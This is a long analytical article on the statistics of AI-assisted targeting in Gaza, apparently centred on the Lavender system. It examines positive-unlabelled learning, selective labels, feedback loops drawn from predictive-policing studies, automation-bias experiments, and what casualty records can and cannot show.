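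These corrections also need every kind of positive to have some chance of being labelled. If analysts never find militants who don't carry phones, there are no labelled cases of that kind to weight, and the model will go on missing them. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* argues that existing approaches either need propensity scores or make overly restrictive assumptions. It proposes a more general assumption, which gave better results in its experiments. This is still an assumption about labelling, so an engineer would have to know how analysts in Gaza had chosen their cases to judge whether it was suitable there.

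There is also some doubt about how well the published methods work without negatives. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many of them rely on confirmed negatives in the validation set, the data engineers use to choose a model's settings. Those negatives would not be available in the situation the methods were designed for. When the researchers compared algorithms under the same rules, none was best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple ones did well. They also note that anyone who can obtain some real negatives can use ordinary supervised learning, which can greatly improve results.

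### Testing a model on past decisions

A model trained on approvals is usually tested on data that depend on the same decisions that produced the approvals, so the test may not show whether the model works. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates this with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him. The records of who returned therefore cover only people whom judges thought safe enough to release, who aren't a random sample of defendants.

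The judge may also know things that the records leave out. Suppose he jails defendants who threaten a witness in the courtroom, and nobody records the threats. The people he releases will then be safer than the people he jails, even when their files look identical. A model tested only on the people he releases will therefore seem more reliable than it would be for the people he jails. An analyst who listens to a suspect's calls has the same kind of unrecorded knowledge.

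*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary by a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes the core of the problem, which is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve. In targeting, this can make a good model and a terrible one look equally good. Suppose engineers compare two models by taking the top 1,000 names from each and counting how many are past approvals. One model picks 1,000 people at random from pattern B, and about 50 of them are past approvals. The other picks everyone in pattern A, which also includes 50. The models tie, although the first list contains about 700 militants and the second 100.

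Bail records have an advantage over a file of approved targets because they show whether a defendant came back to court, a fact the judge can't change. The approval file contains only the analyst's opinion that the man was a militant. If the analyst was wrong, the file will still count the man as a correct answer unless someone establishes after the strike who he was and corrects it.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard statistical adjustments for unrepresentative samples often can't deal with selective labels, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. One likely reason is that when every analyst always dismisses a certain kind of case, the approvals include no examples of it, so reweighting them can't show whether the analysts were right.

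### Is the method unfit for targeting?

Human Rights Watch concludes that positive-unlabelled learning is "not an adequate tool" for informing decisions about who is a lawful military target. Its reasons concern both the mathematics and the consequences of a mistake.

It argues that because most of the population is unconfirmed, the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This is too sweeping as a description of the method. If the known cases are typical, the ranking follows from a proof, and no guess is involved. Guessing comes in at two points: when engineers choose a value for *c*, and when they decide how analysts came to find the people on the list. Human Rights Watch could have made a stronger case by saying so, because the approvals alone can't show whether either guess is right. (It also glosses the unlabelled data as "negative", which they are not. Engineers often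 do treat them as negative during training, and with random labelling this makes the scores too low without changing their order.)

Human Rights Watch correctly warns that the model may flag people for innocent behaviour, but so may any classifier, including one trained on a perfect set of rejections, and so may human analysts. The particular problem with this method is that engineers can't use the training data to measure how often this happens, so they need to check a separate sample by hand. Human Rights Watch also calls the data behind the scores "technically impossible to scrutinize". That may be true for outsiders, and perhaps for an officer who wants to know why one man scored 92, but engineers can measure a model's error rate from a hand-checked sample without understanding how the model works.

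It also objects that an algorithm's criteria for suspicion don't come from the laws of war. This is an objection to the labels, and recording rejections would help only if analysts had applied the legal test when they rejected people. An analyst who thinks every Hamas employee is a target will approve the ministry clerk, and his recorded rejections will be just as wrong as his approvals.

The objection that depends most on the stakes is that the laws of war require an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian, whereas a system that scores everyone starts by assigning each resident some degree of suspicion. Whether that is acceptable is not a mathematical question. When Elkan and Noto's model wrongly flagged a protein, a biologist lost some time reading about it. Errors at the same rate in a targeting system kill people, so a method that is adequate for classifying proteins can be unfit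 for targeting.

Suppose, crudely, that killing a civilian by mistake is 19 times as bad as leaving a militant alone. A strike is then justified only if the man's chance of being a militant is above 19/20, or 95%, before counting anyone else the strike might kill. An officer applying this rule needs a probability, not just a ranking, because the first man on a list may still be more likely to be a civilian than a militant. Positive-unlabelled learning provides a ranking if labelling is random, and a probability only if *c* is also known. It provides neither when analysts choose their cases as they did in the two-pattern example.

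RUSI puts more weight on the threshold than on the method. It argues that, with an accurate system, a high threshold would reduce the number of civilians killed through misidentification, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. It regards the choice of threshold as arguably the point where human involvement matters most. This argument holds if the model ranks people correctly. But if the model gives patterns A and B the same score, any threshold includes both or excludes both, so none can select the militants without also selecting the barbers.

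Human Rights Watch is right to object to using these scores to decide who may be attacked, and the mathematics supports that objection more strongly than the organization's own wording does. It goes too far if it means that the scores should never inform an analyst's work. A rough ranking can reasonably decide which file an analyst reads first, since if the top name is wrong, he loses an hour checking it and can then reject it. The military's public account of Lavender, as a source of leads that an analyst must check independently, describes roughly this use. But the analyst has to spend that hour, because an officer who gives each name 20 seconds and listens only for a male voice would approve the barber as well.

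## Simulations and experiments on brief review and feedback

An officer who approves the barber after 20 seconds puts one household in danger. If engineers then train the model on that approval, it will also score other people like the barber as likely targets. No source establishes that this feedback loop occurred with Lavender in 2023. None of the officers in the press investigations is on record saying that wartime approvals went back into the training data, and Colonel Yoav's remark about officers' feedback concerned May 2021. The effects such a loop would have must be inferred from examples, research on city policing, and experiments in which people receive bad advice from a machine.

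### A second round of the two-pattern example

In the first round of the example, careful analysts approved 10% of the people they examined in pattern A and 70% of those in pattern B, but a model trained only on approvals gave both patterns the same score. Suppose the program now sends officers 500 new people from each pattern. These are all the unexamined people in pattern A, but only one in 13 of those in pattern B.

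This time the officers check only that the target is male. In each group, 95% of the people pass, so the officers approve 475 people from each pattern. Engineers add these approvals to the old ones and retrain the model.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| People who fit the pattern | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Approvals after the first round | 50 (5%) | 350 (5%) |
| After a second round that checks only sex | 525 (52.5%) | 825 (11.8%) |
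| After a second round of careful review | 100 (10%) | 700 (10%) |

The retrained model scores pattern A more than four times as high as pattern B, although analysts who reviewed cases properly had rejected nine out of ten people in pattern A. If the new people are typical of their patterns, the 475 approvals in pattern A consist of 50 militants and 425 civilians, and the 475 in pattern B consist of 350 militants and 125 civilians. On that assumption, more than half of the 950 new training examples are wrong, and nothing in the file distinguishes them from the correct ones.

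Careful review would have added 50 approvals in pattern A and 350 in pattern B, all of them correct. Both patterns would then be at 10%, so the model still couldn't tell them apart, but it would be no worse than before. Keeping only approvals is enough to hide the difference between the patterns, but the model ranks the wrong one first only if review is also brief.

Analysts cleared 450 people in pattern A in the first round. Those people now share the highest score because there is no record of their clearance. A third round that started at the top of the list would send them back to the officers, who would approve the men among them as targets.

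The reversal depends on how the program distributes its suggestions. If it had sent 125 people from pattern A and 875 from pattern B, in proportion to the patterns' sizes, checking only sex would have raised both patterns to 16.9%. When officers approve nearly everyone, their approvals mostly reflect whom the program sent them. The example assumes uneven suggestions, which are plausible because some patterns are easier to search for than others.

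### Drug arrests in Oakland

Police departments face a similar problem when they use past crime records to decide where to patrol, and outsiders can obtain those records more easily. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor of predictive policing software, on drug crimes in Oakland, California. The algorithm uses the crimes police have already recorded to predict the next day's crime in each square of a city grid, and police then give the highest-scoring squares extra attention.

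To judge its predictions, the researchers needed a measure of drug use that did not come from the police. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics, and estimated that people used drugs at roughly the same rate across the city. But the police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

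They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have sent police mostly to places where the records already overstated the problem, and Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. This disparity came from the original records, since the algorithm's predictions in that run did not change its later data, but it is often quoted as evidence of a feedback loop.

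In a separate simulation, the researchers tested feedback by increasing the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and adding the extra crimes to the data for later days. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted squares grew much larger than in the run without feedback. The algorithm predicted more crime in the same places because police had been there, which is also how pattern A rose in the example.

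The 20% was an assumption. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), a dissertation that reviews earlier research on crime records, offers some evidence on whether it is reasonable. One study of 26 American cities found that 10% more officers per resident was associated with a rise of only 1.54% in the rate at which people reported household thefts. But when New York's police changed their strategy in the 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. A target approval is more like a marijuana arrest, which depends largely on where officers look and what they have orders to look for, than like a theft report, which the victim decides whether to make.

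PredPol responded to the Oakland study in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, saying that it does not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce the law selectively. That is a fair objection to treating the Oakland figures as a measurement of its product, but the company also concedes the general point, since it avoids such data for the reason the researchers gave. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, replied to critics in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the simulation doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. Even if the records were representative at the start, extra discoveries in targeted places would make them unrepresentative.

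The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland researchers used no actual PredPol predictions. It also reports that PredPol's founders later studied data from Los Angeles and found that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This is useful evidence that the software was no worse than the people it replaced, but the rates could match because both shared a bias. B. made a similar comparison when he preferred Lavender to a grieving soldier, and neither comparison shows whether the choices were right.

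Lum and Isaac could find the bias because they had a health survey in which people reported their drug use in confidence. Researchers can't expect honest answers from residents of Gaza about whether they belong to an armed group. Engineers who suspected a feedback loop in a targeting model would have to test the model against cases that analysts had investigated independently of it.

### How a small difference can run away

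Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically how far such a loop can go. Their model has one police officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of balls, red for recorded crimes in neighbourhood A and black for those in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour. He learns nothing that day about the other neighbourhood.

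When he does add a ball, the chance that it is red is:

(red balls × A's crime rate) ÷ (red balls × A's crime rate + black balls × B's crime rate)

Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. With 50 balls of each colour, the next new ball has a 47.6% chance of being red, which matches A's share of the crime. With 40 red balls and 60 black ones, the chance falls to 37.7%, because the officer now visits B more often. The imbalance reinforces itself, and the researchers prove that the share of visits to B approaches 100% in the long run, although B has only slightly more crime.

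If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of the officer's time is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from all A to all B is equally likely. This version is closer to brief review, because a check that passes 95% of people in either pattern makes both look equally productive. The reviewing officers' decisions then contain almost no information about which pattern is better, so early chance events and old records decide the outcome.

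The researchers also ran the urn with data from Oakland. The two areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379, and estimated drug use implied that the first should receive 56.7% of the police. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each, the urn moved towards sending all the police to the first area. The researchers then replaced the urn with PredPol's algorithm, retrained on the previous 180 days of data. Its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct share.

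Counting residents' reports equally with the crimes police discovered reduced the error but didn't remove it. The reports helped because people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. The nearest equivalent in targeting would be information that reaches analysts independently of the model, such as an informant's tip about a man the program has never flagged.

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the discoveries. Suppose the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B, and finds one crime on each visit. His log shows 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, although the neighbourhoods are identical. The correction discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves nine from each. Weighting each record according to how often police visit has the same effect, and is the same idea as the propensity scores that researchers use for biased labels. In the simulations, the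 corrected urn appeared to converge on the right shares, and so did PredPol's algorithm, though with a lot of noise.

The correction would help much less in the second round of the two-pattern example. Engineers who knew that the program had sent half of pattern A and one-fourteenth of pattern B could count each new approval in A twice and each one in B 14 times. The 475 approvals in A would become 950 out of 1,000, and the 475 in B would become 6,650 out of 7,000, which is 95% for both patterns. The correction removes the effect of uneven suggestions, but the 95% that remains is the pass rate of the check and doesn't show who is a militant.

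The researchers acknowledge this kind of limit. Their proof assumes that an officer who visits a neighbourhood discovers crime at its true rate, and they warn that without that assumption "the solutions might not continue to work". Runaway growth is also less likely in targeting than in the urn model. A neighbourhood can produce new crimes indefinitely, but a person needs only one approval, so a pattern that fits 1,000 people eventually runs out of people to approve. The loop could continue only if new people began to fit the pattern, as they might if displaced people changed their phones and movements.

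### Simulated decisions to kill

All of this assumes that people approve most of what a machine suggests. Researchers in aviation and medicine have long studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a simulated drone mission. The participants were 135 American undergraduates, who worked with a life-sized robot or a projection of one, and 423 American adults who took part online.

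The researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. In each of 12 rounds, participants then saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, and then heard the robot's opinion. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but not that its advice was random.

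When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58.3% of cases and the online participants in 67.3%. The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the online group, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Making the robot look and act more human had only a small effect. Even with a plain machine that answered in a text box, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time.

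"Overtrust" is a little harsh as a description of all this. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't discover that the advice was worthless, and those who changed their answers had been unsure to begin with. The students who changed theirs had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, against 66 for those who didn't. But an intelligence officer is in a similar position if nobody tells him after a strike who was in the house.

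Participants were also less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. They seem to have wanted stronger grounds for killing than for holding fire. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that people simply defer to a machine, and it suggests that bad advice might sometimes produce too few strikes. But Lavender's reviewers started from the machine's suggestion that a man was a militant, rather than from their own judgement that he was a civilian.

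The students and online volunteers could also take as long as they liked over the final photograph. Their mistakes came from uncertainty and from trust in the robot, so the experiment can't show how many more mistakes a 20-second limit would cause.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds participants received no advice.

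Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the task was harder and when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. The researchers read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

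Switching can be sensible, because the advice was often right. In practice rounds the average participant identified only 2.65 of five aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to listen. Among people who did badly in practice, those who knew more about AI made better decisions about whether to follow its advice. Accuracy rose from about 50% among those with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. AI advice can therefore improve the decisions of people who judge poorly on their own, if they know when to follow it.

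### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, researchers gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. It focuses on the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

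The cadets also responded more to how well tested the adviser was said to be than to whether it was an AI or a human, which made little difference. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers called the adviser thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they said it was still in testing. This is encouraging if the description is true. But officers had been told that Lavender worked after a check reportedly found it 90% accurate, and people who respond sensibly to such assurances would have relied on it more, including at thresholds the check had never covered.

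The researchers credit the cadets' training, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians, who took the test three years earlier. The statistical adjustment accounts for practice scores, but cadets also differ from the public in ways the survey didn't measure, such as the traits that lead people to join the army.

The researchers found no such advantage in accepting good advice. They counted cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, which they call algorithm aversion. These figures probably overstate distrust. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and about 44% of those rounds included AI advice, which gives roughly 520 rounds with advice. The researchers analysed 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which correct advice merely confirmed a cadet's first answer. A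 cadet who then kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice, although he agreed with it.

Even the cadets' low error rate would start a loop in the two-pattern example. Suppose officers in the second round approved every militant and 8.3% of the civilians. They would wrongly approve about 37 people in pattern A and 12 in pattern B, because pattern A has three times as many civilians. Approvals would reach 13.7% of everyone in pattern A and 10.2% in pattern B, so the model would rank the worse pattern first. So few mistakes could change the ranking because the patterns were tied before this round. Reversing the order would take many more mistakes if the model already ranked pattern B far ahead.

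### When people distrust the machine

Rejecting a machine's advice can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite problem with the Patriot missile system in 2003, when failures in its automated identification, human mistakes and a habit of relying on its automatic settings contributed to three deaths. Training people to distrust software in general would have helped in the Patriot case but not on the Vincennes.

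People may also distrust a machine more when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot reported following it blindly, and those who complied gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives.

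These are people's own explanations of their choices, and they may not notice when a machine has swayed them. Still, the result suggests that an officer could readily accept software's identification of a man while rejecting its judgement of how many neighbours it is acceptable to kill with him. If so, moral distrust of machines would offer little protection against Lavender, which supplied names and left the moral choice to people. The estimate of how many people remained in a house was also presented as a factual matter, so an officer could accept it without feeling he had delegated a moral judgement.

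A feedback loop could continue even after people stopped using the software. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and they also applied the bias to ambiguous cases. An analyst who had spent weeks approving Lavender's suggestions might therefore apply some of its assumptions to a file he examined alone. If engineers asked him to check a sample by hand, his labels could make the model look more accurate than it was. The engineers could reduce this risk by choosing analysts who had never worked with the model's output.

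### Volunteers and analysts at war

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could reasonably stand in for the military in their experiment, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from civilians. The West Point results weaken that argument, since cadets followed bad advice less than half as often. Results from untrained volunteers may therefore exaggerate how easily a machine would mislead an experienced analyst who had time to check.

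An analyst at war also faces pressures that neither group did. The cadets assessed ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, for a little course credit. B. was checking dozens of names a day while grieving and under pressure to find more. Wrong suggestions were also much more common in the experiments than they would be in a system that was right 90% of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind with software that is consistently highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. An officer may therefore check a suggestion less carefully after a run of good ones.

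The researchers also distinguish automation bias from an order to trust the machine. If an army's procedures tell personnel to rely on software more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedures, and even a sceptical officer may follow them. This distinction fits B.'s testimony. He knew Lavender made mistakes and could describe the most common one, but training him to recognise automation bias would not have changed the procedure, which required him to check only that the target was a man.

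In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", citing the *Washington Post* investigation of December 2024. They say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. The *Post*'s sources gave review times from three minutes to five hours, but one of them said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male. These accounts are good evidence against treating a 20-second review as typical, but they also support the claim that some officers made no real check of identity.

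The experiments are therefore most relevant to units whose officers had time to question a suggestion and permission to reject it. A unit that checked only for a male voice would have a pass rate close to the 95% in the example, however well its officers had learned to judge a machine's advice.

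## What casualty and strike records can show

After a strike, soldiers can carry out a bomb damage assessment to establish what the bomb hit and whom it killed, which can reveal mistakes that the review before the strike missed. Unlike a file of approvals, these assessments could give a model evidence that is independent of the approving officer's judgment. Some of Abraham's sources said the military had stopped doing them for strikes on junior militants.

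### The check after a strike

In a passage of a 2024 article that Green Social Thought reprinted, Abraham wrote that intelligence staff in earlier Gaza wars checked after an assassination whether the commander was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to bereaved relatives' phone calls. In this war, the sources said, the military abolished the procedure to save time, "at least in relation to junior militants marked using AI". They didn't know how many civilians each strike had killed, or even whether the target had died. An intelligence source had told Local Call in January 2024 that staff followed the procedure only for senior operatives, and that for everyone else they got an air force report on whether the bomb had destroyed the building.

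Abraham cites no order or document for this. The military's reply to him and the IDF's public explanation, last updated in October 2026, cover only what happens before a strike. The closest the military came to an answer was in August 2025, when it said, in reply to a different question, that it used bomb damage assessment to count dead fighters. That doesn't contradict the officers if staff assessed strikes on senior commanders and worked out the deaths of junior men later from other intelligence.

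Suppose aircraft destroy three houses in one night. In the first, the bomb kills a squad member and four relatives. In the second, it kills the brother who had taken over a squad member's old phone, along with nine other people. In the third, the squad member left at midnight, and the bomb kills two other families. The air force reports three destroyed buildings, and without a further check all three strikes look like successes. A proper check would confirm the first identification and make the brother a confirmed negative for the model that ranks people. It would also show that the tracking program's alert for the third house was out of date, but not whether the man who had left was a militant.

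An excessive death toll also goes unrecorded if nobody counts the dead. If planners expected five civilian deaths and 17 people died, nobody can correct the estimate for the next house without that count.

The need to save time doesn't fully explain dropping the check, because staff could have investigated a random sample of strikes. If the true error rate were 10%, a sample of 200 strikes would have estimated it to within about four percentage points. It would also have measured mistakes made between identification and bombing, which the hand-checked sample behind Lavender's reported 90% accuracy did not.

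Even a full assessment might have revealed little about harm to civilians. In Arab News' *Can an Israeli film change the debate*, Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, which documents civilian harm, says that armies generally design these assessments to check whether they hit the target. She says that "no state in the world really knows how to" measure civilian deaths systematically.

### A database of dead fighters

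The military kept a record of the militants it believed it had killed. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the *Guardian*, gave totals from a classified database run by the Military Intelligence Directorate. The database listed 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Intelligence sources said the names came from the groups' own documents, which the reporters couldn't verify.

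By May 2025, the database recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and another 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in all. A source said that each certain death had a specific piece of intelligence attached to it. The reporters obtained the totals without the names or the intelligence. Gaza's Health Ministry, which doesn't separate fighters from civilians, had by then counted about 53,000 dead. The civilian share is therefore:

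(53,000 − 8,900) ÷ 53,000 = 83.2%

Counting only the certain deaths raises it to 86.2%.

The military confirmed that the database exists. Its first reply to the reporters didn't dispute the figures, but three weeks later it asked to "rephrase" and called them incorrect, without supplying others. A press officer may not have checked the figures before the first reply, so the change doesn't prove them right. But if the military knows the correct total, it could publish it to refute the damaging one.

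"At least" in the headline is too strong. The investigation's own sources acknowledged that the database leaves out fighters nobody could identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. It might also miss recent recruits. American intelligence estimates suggest that Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war. If none of them were on the list and they died at the same rate as the listed men, about 2,800 more of the dead would be fighters, and the civilian share would fall to 78%. Lowering the civilian share to two-thirds, the ratio an army spokesman claimed in December 2023, would take nearly 8,800 unnamed dead fighters, about as many as the named ones. Reaching the 1:1 ratio that Netanyahu claimed in 2024 would take 17,600.

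The military's public estimates of dead fighters were much higher than the database's and inconsistent, sometimes falling as the war went on. +972 Magazine lists 13,000 in February 2024, 12,000 a week later, 17,000 that August and 14,000 "with high probability" in October. Halevi gave 20,000 when he announced his retirement in January 2025. An official security source said the early figures relied largely on commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" they had killed. One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead as terrorists, although one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed.

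Those reports came from ground troops, but they show how a record of outcomes can make a model worse. Engineers who used such reports to check a targeting model would have counted nearly every strike as correct. Yossi Sariel, the commander who had imagined the "targets machine", sent his subordinates at Unit 8200 a daily graph of militants killed, which sources called the "war dashboard". An officer who judges success by that graph has no reason to look for mistaken identifications, since each one he finds lowers the count of militants killed.

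The intelligence database is much more carefully compiled, but it also contains only positives. It records what happened to people the directorate already considered militants, so it has no entry for a civilian who died because Lavender confused him with one of them.

### Independent counts

The civilian share also depends on the total number of dead, which the military has disputed. In December 2024 it called the Health Ministry's data "replete with inconsistencies and false determinations", according to NZ Herald. Daily Sabah's *Study puts Gaza death toll over 75,000, challenges inflation claims* reports that a senior officer told Israeli media in January 2026 that the figures were broadly accurate, and that the army then said this view did not reflect official data. Researchers have mostly found the ministry's count too low. The 2025 paper *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality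 estimation* notes that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting.

The best independent check on the ministry's count is a household survey that didn't use its lists. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (2026), Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households across Gaza around the start of January 2025, asking people to list members of their household who had died. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January, against the ministry's 49,090, according to The New Arab's *Lancet study estimates Gaza death toll above 75,000 in first 16 months* (2026). Women, children and people over 64 made up 42,200 of the dead, or about 56%. Ayyub (2026) reports that this composition was roughly in line with the ministry's.

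| Fighters killed | Total deaths | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 8,900 (database, May 2025) | 53,000 (ministry, May 2025) | 83% |
| 20,000 (Halevi, January 2025) | 49,090 (ministry, January 2025) | 59% |
| 20,000 (Halevi, January 2025) | 75,200 (survey, January 2025) | 73% |

According to the survey, 33,000 of the dead were men aged 18 to 64. Even if all of them were fighters, most of the dead were women, minors and old people, and so were civilians apart from any fighters among them. Unless the survey is badly wrong, this rules out a 1:1 ratio of civilians to fighters killed in those 15 months.

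A rough calculation narrows the range a little. Men of that age make up about a quarter of Gaza's population. If civilian deaths were proportional to each group's share of the population, the 42,200 would be three-quarters of all civilian deaths. That would mean about 56,300 civilians and 18,900 fighters were killed. The estimate for fighters is close to Halevi's figure and far above the database's.

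But civilian men probably ran greater risks than women and children, because they went out for food and dug neighbours out of the rubble. If B.'s account is right, they could also be approved as targets by a check that looked only for a male voice. This calculation counts every extra civilian man who died for these reasons as a fighter, so 18,900 is best read as an upper limit on the number of fighters killed. On these figures, a civilian share of three-quarters or more seems likely. The figures can't show how many of the dead men Lavender misidentified, because statistics on age and sex don't distinguish a misidentified man from a real fighter.

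### Why a high civilian share does not show a faulty model

A civilian share of 83% doesn't by itself show that the software picked the wrong people. The share could be that high even if the software never made a mistake, if the military bombed each militant at home and killed about five other people with him. The table below assumes that the bomb kills everyone present and that everyone except the target is a civilian.

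| Where the marked man is | No wrong identifications | 10% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0% civilian | 10% | 50% |
| At home with four others | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| At home with ten others | 91% | 92% | 95% |

A.'s example is a man at home with ten others. In that case, a model that is wrong a tenth of the time raises the civilian share of deaths by less than one percentage point compared with a perfect model. The uncertainty about unnamed fighters alone is several times larger, so the casualty totals can't be used to distinguish a good model from a fairly bad one.

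The totals also cover deaths from artillery, tanks and ground troops. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data from Acled, which tracks political violence, that put the civilian share of deaths at 94% in the offensive that began in March 2025. But Abraham's sources had said a year earlier that the military was no longer mass-producing junior targets to bomb at home, partly because of American pressure. Displacement and the destruction of most homes had also made the programs that located people less useful. Officers may have resumed the practice, and Acled's method differs from the database's. Still, the civilian share was this high long after Lavender's use reportedly peaked, which is a reason not to treat civilian deaths as a measure of the system's accuracy.

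### Identity, place, limit and weapon

Misidentification could have raised the toll, but so could the decisions to bomb people at home, to accept many civilian deaths per strike, and to use a bomb that destroyed the whole building.

The public evidence is strongest for strikes on homes. In the first month of the war, according to UN figures that Abraham cites, 6,120 of the dead belonged to 1,340 families. That was more than half of all deaths and an average of 4.6 per family. This clustering suggests that many people died at home with their relatives, but it doesn't show why the military chose a particular house. The target might have been a man Lavender had marked, a weapons store, or someone in the building next door.

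Strikes on homes can also fail when the target has been correctly identified. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) quotes one soldier in the film "Naza" remembering a Palestinian man who had gone out and left his phone behind. The bomb killed his two young daughters. A casualty list would record the children's deaths but not that their father was the target.

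Strikes on senior commanders show that many civilians can die under high casualty limits even when the military identifies its target correctly. One source told Abraham that the military authorised the deaths of about 300 civilians to kill Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, on 17 October 2023. Officers had only an imprecise location for him, so aircraft destroyed several buildings. A resident recalled that about 50 bodies were found on the first day of a five-day search. Officers already knew who Nofal was, so a better model for recognising militants would not have prevented these deaths.

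To tell permissive limits from bad estimates, one needs to know how many deaths the planners expected. Airwars and Sky News matched 17 strikes in videos published by the Israeli military to places where Airwars had documented civilian harm. Those strikes reportedly killed more than 400 civilians, or about 24 per strike, but they aren't a random sample, so this figure can't be used to estimate the average for all strikes. Tripp told Arab News that such strikes in Gaza rarely seem to have gone wrong and by all impressions "went ahead as intended". That may be so, but the videos don't include the estimate the commander saw beforehand. Without such estimates, it is also hard to judge the claim in "Naza" that someone once approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians. The military denies it, and The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that the film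 offers no support beyond one interviewee.

Three of Abraham's sources said the military used only unguided bombs on junior men marked by Lavender, to save more expensive ones. One explained that it would therefore spare a junior target in a high-rise, where killing him would take an expensive bomb that could destroy a single floor, but would flatten a low building with everyone inside. Neither casualty totals nor satellite images show which kind of bomb was used. Ben Daniel cites a UN analysis of satellite images that found about 193,000 damaged or destroyed buildings by July 2025, but that count also doesn't show who or what each strike was aimed at.

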